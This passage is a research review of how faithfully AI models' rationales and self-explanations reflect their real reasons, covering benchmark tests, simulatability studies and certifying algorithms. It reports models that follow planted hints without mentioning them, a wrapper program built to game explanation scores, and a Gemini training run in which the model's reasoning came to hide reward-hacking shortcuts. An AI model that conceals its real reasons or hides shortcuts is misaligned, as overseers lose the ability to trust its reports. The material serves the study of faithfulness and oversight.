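They suggest also training the model on texts with random words missing, so that such texts are no longer unlike its training data. This reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but it changed the scores a great deal. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of the best selections found by random search fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Much of the original score may therefore have come from the unfamiliar inputs. The remedy is useful for developers who have yet to train their model, but if a hospital already uses a model, retraining it this way would produce scores for a different model.

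Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deliberately exploited the same weakness. They put a model inside a program that detects whether the input is a complete text, a rationale alone or a text with the rationale removed. The program returns the model's normal output for a complete text, a probability of 1 for a rationale alone and 0 for the remaining text. In the example of the patient's notes, sufficiency would become −0.10 and comprehensiveness 0.90, the best values possible, although the predictions and rationales that doctors see would not change.

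On film reviews, this trick raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for one method of highlighting words. It raised the score of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, while the best method without the trick scored 0.38. An honest developer would not use the trick, but Hsia and colleagues argue that trying hard to score well on a good benchmark should lead to better explanations, and here it need not. Even without a trick, trying random selections and keeping the one that scored best beat LIME on sufficiency in nine out of ten comparisons by Hase and colleagues. A good score is therefore better evidence for a rationale that was not chosen to maximise that score.

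### When the selector has already decided

The design by Lei and colleagues largely avoids the problem of strange inputs because the encoder is trained on the generator's selections. The encoder also cannot use any word that the generator leaves out. DeYoung and colleagues therefore regard such rationales as faithful by construction.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, reject this conclusion. They imagine a generator, which they call a selector, containing an opaque classifier that reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive. The generator then selects the first word if the review is positive and the first two words if it is not. The second network only has to learn that one word means "positive" and two words mean "negative". The system can be as accurate as the hidden classifier, and its rationales are short, connected and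 sufficient, so it would score well under the cost function of Lei and colleagues.

A reader would notice that "The" is a poor reason for liking a film. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe a selector that is harder to detect, which classifies the review first and then picks the three most positive or most negative words to match. Applied to pneumonia, a selector could predict low risk because a patient's notes mention asthma, but pass on only "aged 34, normal blood pressure". The second network really would base its prediction on age and blood pressure, so the rationale would be true of that network. But it would misdescribe the system as a whole, which is what the doctor relies on.

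The argument shows that this design does not guarantee faithfulness, but not that selectors usually encode the decision in the words they select. Zheng and colleagues also trained two such systems on film reviews and replaced single words with synonyms, for example "story" with "narrative". When the prediction stayed the same, the rationale still changed about a third of the time in one system and a quarter in the other. In the first system, most of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what they would have got by guessing. These results suggest that people do not understand how the selectors choose, but a selector could be unstable in this way without encoding a decision.

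*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) attributes such hidden signals to training the two networks together, which lets them develop a private code. The paper's test for these signals, EVAL-X, gives the rationales to a separate network that has learned to predict correct answers from randomly chosen parts of the input. This network has not learned the code, so a rationale like "The" should not help it predict the answer.

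A better disguised selection can still pass EVAL-X, however. For each film review, Hsia and colleagues selected the ten words most typical of the model's prediction, regardless of how the model had reached it. The separate network got 84% right from these words, close enough to the original model's 92.5% that EVAL-X did not flag the selection. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives the exact conditions under which a selection carries no hidden information, shows that earlier methods violate them, and presents a method that provably meets them.

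### Predicting what the model will do

One can also judge a rationale by whether reading it makes someone better at predicting the model, which researchers call *simulatability*. In the easier version of the test, an observer sees an input and an explanation and guesses the model's output for that input. In the harder version, the observer guesses what the model will do with other inputs. Zerilli requires explanations in terms of beliefs and aims to support this harder kind of prediction.

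The easier version has an obvious flaw, which is that the explanation may give away the answer. "The patient will probably return to hospital because the risk is high" allows anyone to guess the prediction, and explains nothing. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They first measure how much an explanation adds to what the observer could guess from the input:

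gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

They then separate the explanations that leak the output, meaning the observer can guess it without seeing the input, from those that don't. The final score is the average of the two groups' gains, with each group counted equally. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the output and raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 95%, while the other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 30.5 percentage points, but the final score is (35 − 10) / 2 = 12.5.

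A leaky explanation can still be good, since a good reason for an answer usually points to it. By the same measure, explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. Half of the adjusted score can therefore depend on the 3% of cases that don't leak. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether averaging the leaky and non-leaky groups solves the problem, because trivial explanations still count in the leaky group. It proposes training a student model with explanations and then testing it without them.

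An explanation is less likely to give away the answer when the predictor is asked about a different input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) used this version of the test to compare explanations from two sources. Three small language models each answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage, once without and once with an explanation of the first answer. The test covered 1,204 pairs of questions. For some explanations, a program altered parts of the passage to score how much each affected the answer, and a template turned the scores into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The models wrote the other explanations themselves, either as reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it.

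| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning by the model | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8 to 9 |
| The model's justification after answering | 3 to 4 |
| Most influential part, rewritten fluently by another model | about 2 |
| Most influential words only | −1 to 1 |

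The poor result for fluent rewriting shows that good prose does not make an explanation informative. The success of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. One passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. A model's reasoning included this detail, and GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would not answer a question about the Eastern office. But the omission is a fact about the passage, so it would help predict how any competent reader would respond. Hong and Roth tested for this effect by using one model's reasoning to predict the others. Llama 3's reasoning gave a gain of 24 points for Llama 3 itself and about 18 for the other two models. So most of the benefit apparently came from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

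Using language models as observers creates further problems. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) chose test cases so that the model under study answered about half of them correctly. An observer that always gave the correct answer would therefore match the model in about 50% of cases. Yet on several datasets, observers that knew only the task and the names of the possible answers matched it in more than 70%. They must have repeated at least 40% of the model's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Explanations added little because agreement was already so high without them.

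An earlier study had tried to prevent such guessing by replacing answers such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues found that the best explanation was then the word "surgeon" itself, which beat every concept-based explanation even though it only defines the label and gives the observer no information about the model. They recommend including a trivial explanation like this in every such comparison, and testing mainly on cases that the model gets wrong. Their observers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so people and stronger models may make better use of explanations.

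### What a highlighted region stands for

All these scores depend on the assumption that the reader knows what the rationale refers to, which is often false for images. Rudin's two heat maps of a husky show that people can see a dog's face in a map that represents something else in the model, or nothing in particular. In *Semantic match*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) say that such an explanation lacks a *semantic match*, meaning that what it captures is not what the reader takes it to mean.

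They argue that critics have wrongly extended this problem from images to tables. A single pixel means nothing, so a heat map can only mark a region, and the reader must guess which pattern in it mattered. But each column in a patient's record has a name and a fixed way of measuring it. If an explanation gives most weight to systolic blood pressure, a doctor knows what that is and can object, for example, that the value is a side effect of a drug she is giving. Tables still have some of this problem, since a combination of two kidney values may stand for a stage of kidney damage that has no column of its own. Text lies in between, because many words depend on their context.

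Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, support the distinction by showing that the same calculation can explain a decision in one case and baffle people in another. One looks for the input *x*′ closest to the real input *x* that changes the model's output:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

For a loan application, the result might be that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. For a photograph, it is often a pattern of changes too small to see that makes the model confidently give a wrong label. Some researchers say this explains little because so many pixels change at once. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a network, and that this explains no more than changing many. Neither change explains the label because the changed pixels have no meaning attached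 to them.

Cinà and colleagues propose a test for interpretations of image heat maps. If someone thinks a heat map for "dog" highlights the tail, they check whether all images with similar maps have highlighted tails, and whether all images with visible tails produce similar maps. The test is incomplete because Cinà and colleagues leave open how to measure similarity.

They also concede that an explanation with a semantic match can still be unfaithful. Even a faithful one may leave a doctor puzzled. If she reads that asthma lowered the predicted risk, she knows what "asthma" means but still has to work out why it lowered the risk.

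### Good scores for bad rationales

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that no single measure of an explanation's quality suffices for every task. The same caution applies to tests of free-text explanations. One inserts a word into the input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that a model can get a perfect score on this test by predicting at random and repeating the whole input as its explanation.

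| Criterion | What it tests | How a bad rationale can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with passages that people marked | Whether the rationale looks right to people | It quotes the expected passage, although the model relied on something else |
| Sufficiency | Whether the model reaches the same prediction from the rationale alone | It signals a decision already made, for instance by its number of words |
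| Comprehensiveness | Whether the model loses confidence without the rationale | Removing it leaves a text so strange that confidence falls anyway |
| EVAL-X | Whether a separate network can predict the correct answer from the rationale | It consists of words typical of the predicted answer |
| Simulatability on the same input | Whether an observer can guess the output | It states the output |
| Simulatability on other inputs | Whether an observer can predict further outputs | It gives facts about the task that help to predict any competent model |
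| Semantic match | Whether the reader knows what the rationale refers to | It names a clear feature that the model did not use |
| Mention of an inserted word | Whether free text includes a word that changed the prediction | It repeats the entire input |
| Interchange interventions | Whether swapping internal states has the predicted effect | It relies on a mapping flexible enough to do the computation itself |

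## Whether a model's stated reason must be its real reason

Researchers designed most of these criteria to catch stated reasons that the model did not use. Not everyone who relies on a prediction has to care whether the model used the reason it gave. If the reason is true and supports the prediction, that may seem to be enough. Philosophers have debated a similar question about people's beliefs for decades.

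### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Epistemologists distinguish having good reasons for a belief from holding the belief because of them. They call the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the *basing relation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the usual view is that a belief must be based on a reason to be justified. In *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (1997), Korcz calls a belief merely justifiable when someone has good reasons for it but has not connected them with the belief.

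In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer tested this idea with the story of a superstitious lawyer. All the evidence shows that the lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and sees that it is correct. But he badly wants to believe that the police have found the murderer of all eight victims, and only his faith in the cards can overcome this wish. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer believes in the client's innocence solely because of the cards, he neither knows it nor is justified in believing it. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, think the lawyer's belief is plausibly justified but may fall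 short of knowledge.

People who rely on the lawyer don't need to settle this dispute. A judge who follows the argument can accept the conclusion because of it, so the cards don't matter. But someone deciding whether to trust the lawyer's opinion of the next client should worry about the cards, because the lawyer will probably rely on them again.

Suppose a model reports that 91 is not a prime number because 7 × 13 = 91. Anyone can do the multiplication, which proves the claim. A user who does it no longer has to rely on the model, even if the model had memorised the fact and never multiplied anything.

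Few reasons in medicine or lending settle the matter in this way. A pneumonia patient's youth and normal blood pressure support treatment at home, but a doctor who relies on them will go wrong if the model actually gave a low risk score because the patient has asthma. An omission does less harm if the real cause was another good reason, such as a normal oxygen level. The user most needs to know whether the stated reason leaves out a defect in the model.

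The philosopher Marshall Swain proposed, roughly, that a belief is also based on a reason that would have produced it if the actual cause had been absent. One can test for such a reason in a model by removing the suspected cause of its prediction. If the network still predicts a low risk when the record no longer mentions asthma, the other facts were enough for that prediction.

But a cause of a belief is not always a reason for it. Alvin Plantinga imagined someone who is so rattled by suddenly seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause the belief but is not his reason for holding it. Similarly, changing a model's input can change its answer merely by disturbing the model, so experiments on stated reasons need to control for this.

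Most epistemologists also distinguish being justified in a belief from being able to justify it. As Bondy and Carter explain, a nervous person may forget good reasons for a belief when asked. Another may believe something for bad reasons and discover good ones only when challenged. The reasons a model gives or omits when asked therefore do not prove which ones played a part in its prediction, even if those it gives are good.

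### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models can write reasoning that leaves out what influenced their answers. They asked models to reason step by step, but biased the prompts towards particular options, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models often followed the bias and wrote reasoning that supported the favoured option without mentioning the bias. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. These models also often used hints planted in the prompts without mentioning them.

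Such experiments can show that a particular explanation is incomplete, because the experimenters know what they planted. But they cannot measure how often models leave out causes that nobody planted, which are the ones a doctor or a judge would need to know about.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested explanations that models wrote after answering. The study put a sentence before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, claiming that an expert had concluded that a certain option, always a wrong one, was right. Three small models chose that option about 22% of the time without the sentence and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it. When then asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in 1.8% or less of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

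The reasons in most of these explanations do badly by Swain's standard. The models rarely chose the wrong option without the hint, so the other reasons they cited would usually not have led them to it. Qwen3-8B, the model with the highest rate, also mentioned the expert mostly in the wrong cases, doing so for 16.7% of the questions on which it had resisted the hint but only 3.1% of those on which it had followed it.

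The low rates are unlikely to be counting errors. Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that a program had flagged as mentioning the expert, and searched the rest for mentions the program had missed. The search found eight missed mentions among 8,464 explanations. Seven of these broke off just before the word for the expert because the study limited explanations to 48 tokens (word fragments). A longer limit might have revealed more mentions. The models were also small, and the study switched off the long reasoning that some of them can do.

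Tests with hints may become less useful as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they work only when a hint sways the model, which happens less and less often. If a model ignores a hint, it has no influence to disclose, but its other explanations may still be wrong. Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable test designed specifically for the faithfulness of reasoning.

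### Supplying what was missing

If a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that some fact about the option is missing, one can test that reason by adding the fact and asking again. Rastogi (2026) tried this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using questions whose candidate answers each came with a short profile.

One question was which of two films had the director who died later, with six films offered as answers. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile giving the year the director died. The sentence came from another film's profile, with the name changed, and was not true of this film, but the model's stated objection was only that the information was missing. Given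 the question again, with no record of its earlier answer, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

Rastogi also added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football, and added each of the two sentences to a film the model had not mentioned. None of these changes affected the answer, so in this case the missing fact did seem to matter.

The overall results are much less clear. In one part of the study, three models with 7 to 8 billion weights answered 387 four-option questions. On 25 questions, the model switched to the rejected option when the missing fact was added to the profile but not when the irrelevant sentence was added. On 7, the reverse happened. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the study's 12 comparisons. But on the other 350 or so questions, the two sentences had the same effect. Three other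 models showed no reliable difference, though the study was too small to rule one out.

The strongest result concerned an irrelevant sentence rather than the model's stated reasons. With six options, putting this sentence in an option's profile was more likely to make the model choose that option if the model had rejected it than if the model had not mentioned it. The sentence made the model choose only the rejected option on 36 questions, and only the unmentioned one on 9. The rejected option is usually the model's second choice, so a small disturbance may be enough to put it first. This resembles the case of Sylvia, since the sentence changes the answer without being a reason for it.

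Even if a model switches to the rejected option because the missing fact is supplied, this shows only that the model responds to the fact when it is present, not that the fact's absence caused the earlier rejection. If the model doesn't switch, the stated reason may still have contributed to the rejection, because the option may have had other faults as well. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

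Checking the model's reasons against the profile was simpler and more revealing. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints concerned a fact that the profile did contain, so a user could dismiss them without running the model again. The study also shows how fragile such measurements are. An early version of the program that read the models' answers mistook a rejected option for the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check. With that error, six of the 12 comparisons would have appeared significant instead of four.

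### Models that edit their own inputs

An experimenter can also ask a model to change an input just enough to change its own answer. If the model calls a film review positive, it has to rewrite the review so that it would call the new version negative. The experimenter then gives it that version and checks whether the answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion weights. The models classified film reviews in one task and judged whether one sentence follows from another in the other.

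The study measures faithfulness as the share of edits that change the model's answer. After allowing for the task, the model family and the wording of the prompt, each doubling in model size went with a gain of 12 percentage points. At that rate, the six doublings from 1 billion to 64 billion weights add 72 points, so the trend cannot continue for much longer.

The gain probably reflects general skill as well as self-knowledge. Anyone can change almost any competent model's answer by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" throughout a review, without knowing how the model works. To separate the two, one would have to compare a model's own edits with edits another model makes to change its answer. Still, the method has the practical advantage that a user can immediately check a model's claim that an edit would change its answer by running the edited text.

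Kalyvas and colleagues found that a natural way to improve the edits can make them misleading. When they asked the model to identify the key reasons for its answer before editing those parts, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, which made the explanations more plausible. But the edits also changed the model's answer less often, so the explanations were less faithful.

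### Explanations that help predict a model

The study by Mayne and colleagues makes the best case for self-explanations. It tests the simulatability of 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another language model then predicts, with and without the explanation, what the first model will answer for a second patient who differs in at most two features. The study uses 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Nearly all the second cases come from real records, which avoids the strange inputs that are a problem in other tests.

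The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. In the study, every model's explanations improved the predictor's accuracy on average, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, with scores between 11% and 37%. Scores were lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest for diabetes, at 43%.

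As in Hong and Roth's study, some of this help may come from information about the task rather than the model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
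| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In all five families, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models did, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some knowledge of itself that an outsider lacks. The difference seems real but small. Explanations from another model gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting. This doesn't matter to a user who wants good predictions, but a user who wants to know what actually influenced the model has gained much less than one would think from the headline figures.

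For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it followed the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

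This example suggests that a model may cite a respectable principle when its real reason is a bias, but that was not the usual pattern. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more misleading if the second person differed in education or occupation, but not if the person differed in race, sex or age. Models apparently had trouble explaining how they used the facts most relevant to the task. Random variation accounts for part of the remaining error, since a model that sometimes changes its answer to the same question cannot be fully predictable. Even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score only 78%, while its explanations achieved 36%.

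Model size mattered less here than in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues. Scores rose with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. Mayne and colleagues also warn that their score is an average and that these models had no obvious incentive to mislead. A doctor can learn from an average that explanations tend to help, but not whether the one she is reading is misleading.

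### Training models to give their real reasons

If models often fail to report what influenced their answers, developers might train them to report it more reliably. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to do this, using a reward based on the inserted-word test for free-text explanations.

Suppose the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then add the word "secretly" before "stayed late", and the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy because the word changed the answer, and should leave it out if the word had made no difference. During training, the model earned a reward of 1 when its explanation followed this rule and 0 otherwise.

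The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the model's answer and whether the model mentioned that word. Suppose the word changes the answer in 50 of 100 cases. If the model mentions it in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, gets no credit. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a kind of question not used in training.

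In an earlier stage of the study, Cheah and colleagues trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became good at this, with a correlation above 0.66, but still had trouble mentioning the same influences in their explanations. So a model may be able to identify an influence but leave it out of its explanation. A user who suspects a particular influence may learn more by asking about it directly, at least if the model has had this training.

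The training did not carry over well to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama 3.1 8B got slightly better at reporting the influence of a user's opinion, but training on opinions did not help it report the influence of random words. Neither direction worked for Qwen3-8B, and the researchers can't yet explain the difference. This poor transfer matters to anyone who relies on these explanations, because the influences that worry users most, such as the asthma pattern, are ones that nobody has thought to insert.

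Training can also make stated reasons worse. Developers score a model's solutions during training, and the model may learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

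If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then the reasoning left out about 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and about 46 of every 126 at the end. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was using fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the omissions. This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

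Google's method penalized the model for mentioning a shortcut, whether or not the model had taken one. Cheah and colleagues instead rewarded the model for mentioning an influence only when a separate test had shown that the influence was real. Their method therefore needs such a test for every influence it covers, which helps explain why it is hard to extend.

### Judging reasons by their use

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) think, in *From Plausible to Actionable*, that people should also judge self-explanations by whether they help someone make an informed decision and act on it. They describe these explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful.

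They give several reasons to doubt faithfulness. Asking for an explanation can change the decision the model is supposed to explain. A model may answer the same question differently when asked again, or change its answer because a comma is missing. It may also keep its answer after experimenters remove the relevant words, because it relies on what it learned in training. They conclude that the usual tests, which alter the input and compare the outputs, do not suit language models.

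These are good reasons to distrust a single test on a single question. They count less against a study like that of Mayne and colleagues, because random variation makes a model harder to predict but would not produce a consistent gain over thousands of pairs. Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model has no access to the process behind its answers, but the small advantage models have in explaining themselves suggests that this claim is too strong.

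Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating self-explanations as arguments that a person can assess. A model advising a doctor would present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to her, rather than give its own diagnosis and reasons. Several models could argue for different views. Models could also put technical explanations from other methods into plain language, though Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the models may distort or invent things.

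The paper calls usefulness a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute, and says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is in tension with the advice to treat explanations as arguments, since an argument can be sound whoever offers it and for whatever motive. Whether the warning applies depends on whether the user is acting on a claim about the case or a claim about the model. If a model's explanation for a diagnosis is that the patient's rash appeared two days after a new antibiotic, the doctor can check this in the record and act on it even if the model based its diagnosis on something else. But if a loan applicant is told that a bank's model refused her because of her low income, she may spend a year earning more and still be refused, because the real reason was her postcode.

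### Judging reasons by the model's internals

Eftekharizadeh takes a much stricter view of what one can learn from an explanation. Suppose a hint changes a model's answer, but the explanation doesn't mention the hint. The part of the computation that produced the explanation may have used the hint without naming it, or it may never have used the hint and may have invented a reason to fit the answer. The text is the same in both cases, so one can distinguish them only with evidence from inside the model.

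Such evidence is also easy to misread, because what seems to show that the explanation used the hint often has another cause. Eftekharizadeh therefore compares each result with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the hint. For example, the study copied internal states from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained. This moved the model's prediction of the explanation's next word by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself. States from a run whose hint named another option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting states from a different run, whatever hint that run contained.

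In another test, the researcher looked for a direction in the activations that indicated which option the hint had named. Each of the three main models had one, and it accounted for about 94% to 97% of the relevant variation. In one model, however, erasing it had no measurable effect on the explanation. The strongest effect in another model exceeded that of a random direction with similar geometry, but a meaningless direction, fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels, reproduced 61% to 76% of it.

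Another model passed one of these tests, but the evidence is doubtful because the real edit and the control changed the activations by different amounts. Changing the hint also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion, so the model might have responded to the disagreement rather than to the option named. Eftekharizadeh concludes from a failed test only that a connection between the explanation and the real cause of the answer is "not established", since the model may use the hint in some way that the test did not examine.

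This standard would improve many of the studies that look inside models, including some that use swaps to confirm an account of a computation. But it addresses a narrower question than most users have. Users mainly want to know what caused the model's answer, and the same study established this without looking inside, by asking each question with and without the hint. They need evidence from the model's internals to tell whether an explanation draws on that cause or only happens to agree with it. This distinction matters when they must rely on an explanation and nobody can repeat the experiment.

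Someone must suspect a cause before they can ask a question with and without it. The proposal by Herrewijnen and colleagues helps somewhat, because a model that has to argue against sending a pneumonia patient home may mention the asthma it left out when arguing for it. But the model may still leave out the asthma if it learned from hospital records in which patients with asthma did well.

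## Rationales that can be checked without trusting the model

A *checkable rationale* is one whose correctness a person can establish without trusting the model that produced it. For some problems, a program can return a reason that proves its answer. For example, 7 × 13 = 91 proves that 91 is not prime. But a doctor who reads a model's reasons for a prediction about a pneumonia patient, such as the patient's youth and normal blood pressure, cannot tell what the model left out. The view that a reason is enough is strongest where checkable rationales exist.

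### Answers that come with a certificate

Mehlhorn and Schweitzer, in *Progress on Certifying Algorithms*, describe programs that take an input *x* and return an output *y* and a certificate *w*. The user then checks, by hand or with a second program, that *w* proves *y* is correct for *x*. Computer scientists call the underlying method a certifying algorithm. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues surveyed the field in 2011.

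Suppose a manager wants to divide the staff into two shifts, but some pairs refuse to work together. One can draw a point for each person and a line between the two people in each pair. The division is possible exactly when every point can be coloured red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no. A certifying program returns the colouring if the answer is yes, and otherwise an odd cycle, which is a closed path through an odd number of points. Mehlhorn notes that a simple change to the standard algorithm is enough to make it certifying.

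To check a colouring, the manager makes sure that every line has one red end and one blue end. Suppose instead that the program answers no and returns the cycle Ann, Bob, Cem, Dee, Eve and back to Ann. The manager confirms that each of these five pairs refuses to work together. If Ann is red, Bob must be blue, Cem red, Dee blue and Eve red. But then Eve and Ann are both red, and they won't work together either. Starting with blue fails in the same way, so no division is possible.

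This reason is better than the one about the pneumonia patient because nothing the program left out could overturn it. Even if there are 500 other employees, no fact about them will make the five fit into two shifts.

The certificate does not show how the program found the cycle, and the manager does not need to know. Mehlhorn, in *Certifying Algorithms*, points out that a company could even keep the program secret and publish only the checker. Rudin's complaint about secret formulas would have little force against such a program. The manager does have to understand why an odd cycle rules out a division, because otherwise they would be trusting whoever designed the check.

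Checking certificates can also catch errors in a program with a good record. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, included a program that tests whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. People used the program intensively for two years before anyone discovered a bug. If users had checked a certificate for each answer, they could have caught the first wrong one, though a failed check would not have told them the right answer.

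### Accepting a proof before understanding it

A computer can check a certificate millions of lines long, which few people could do. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly write such proofs in a language called Lean, and a small program, the kernel, checks every step. Until recently, writing these proofs was extremely slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years.

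The first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's Claude model wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents did the work. A much larger team, with 1,000 agents, later reproduced such a proof, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

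Nobody understands the computation by which these models found the 13 million lines, but the lines could be checked without understanding it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading his own project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and ran a program that compares what it proves with the intended statement. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that it checks out. People did understand the argument in this case. Buzzard says the work follows a published account of a proof that mathematicians already accepted, so it tells them essentially nothing new about the theorem.

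In November mathematicians accepted two new results without understanding either. One was VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the *permanent*, a number computed from a square table. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Computing the determinant of an *n* × *n* table takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. A day later, the complexity theorist Aaronson understood only a little of the arguments, but he wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the Lean versions certified them to a level considerably beyond what a journal would normally demand.

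The other result was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof and looked forward to work explaining its new ideas.

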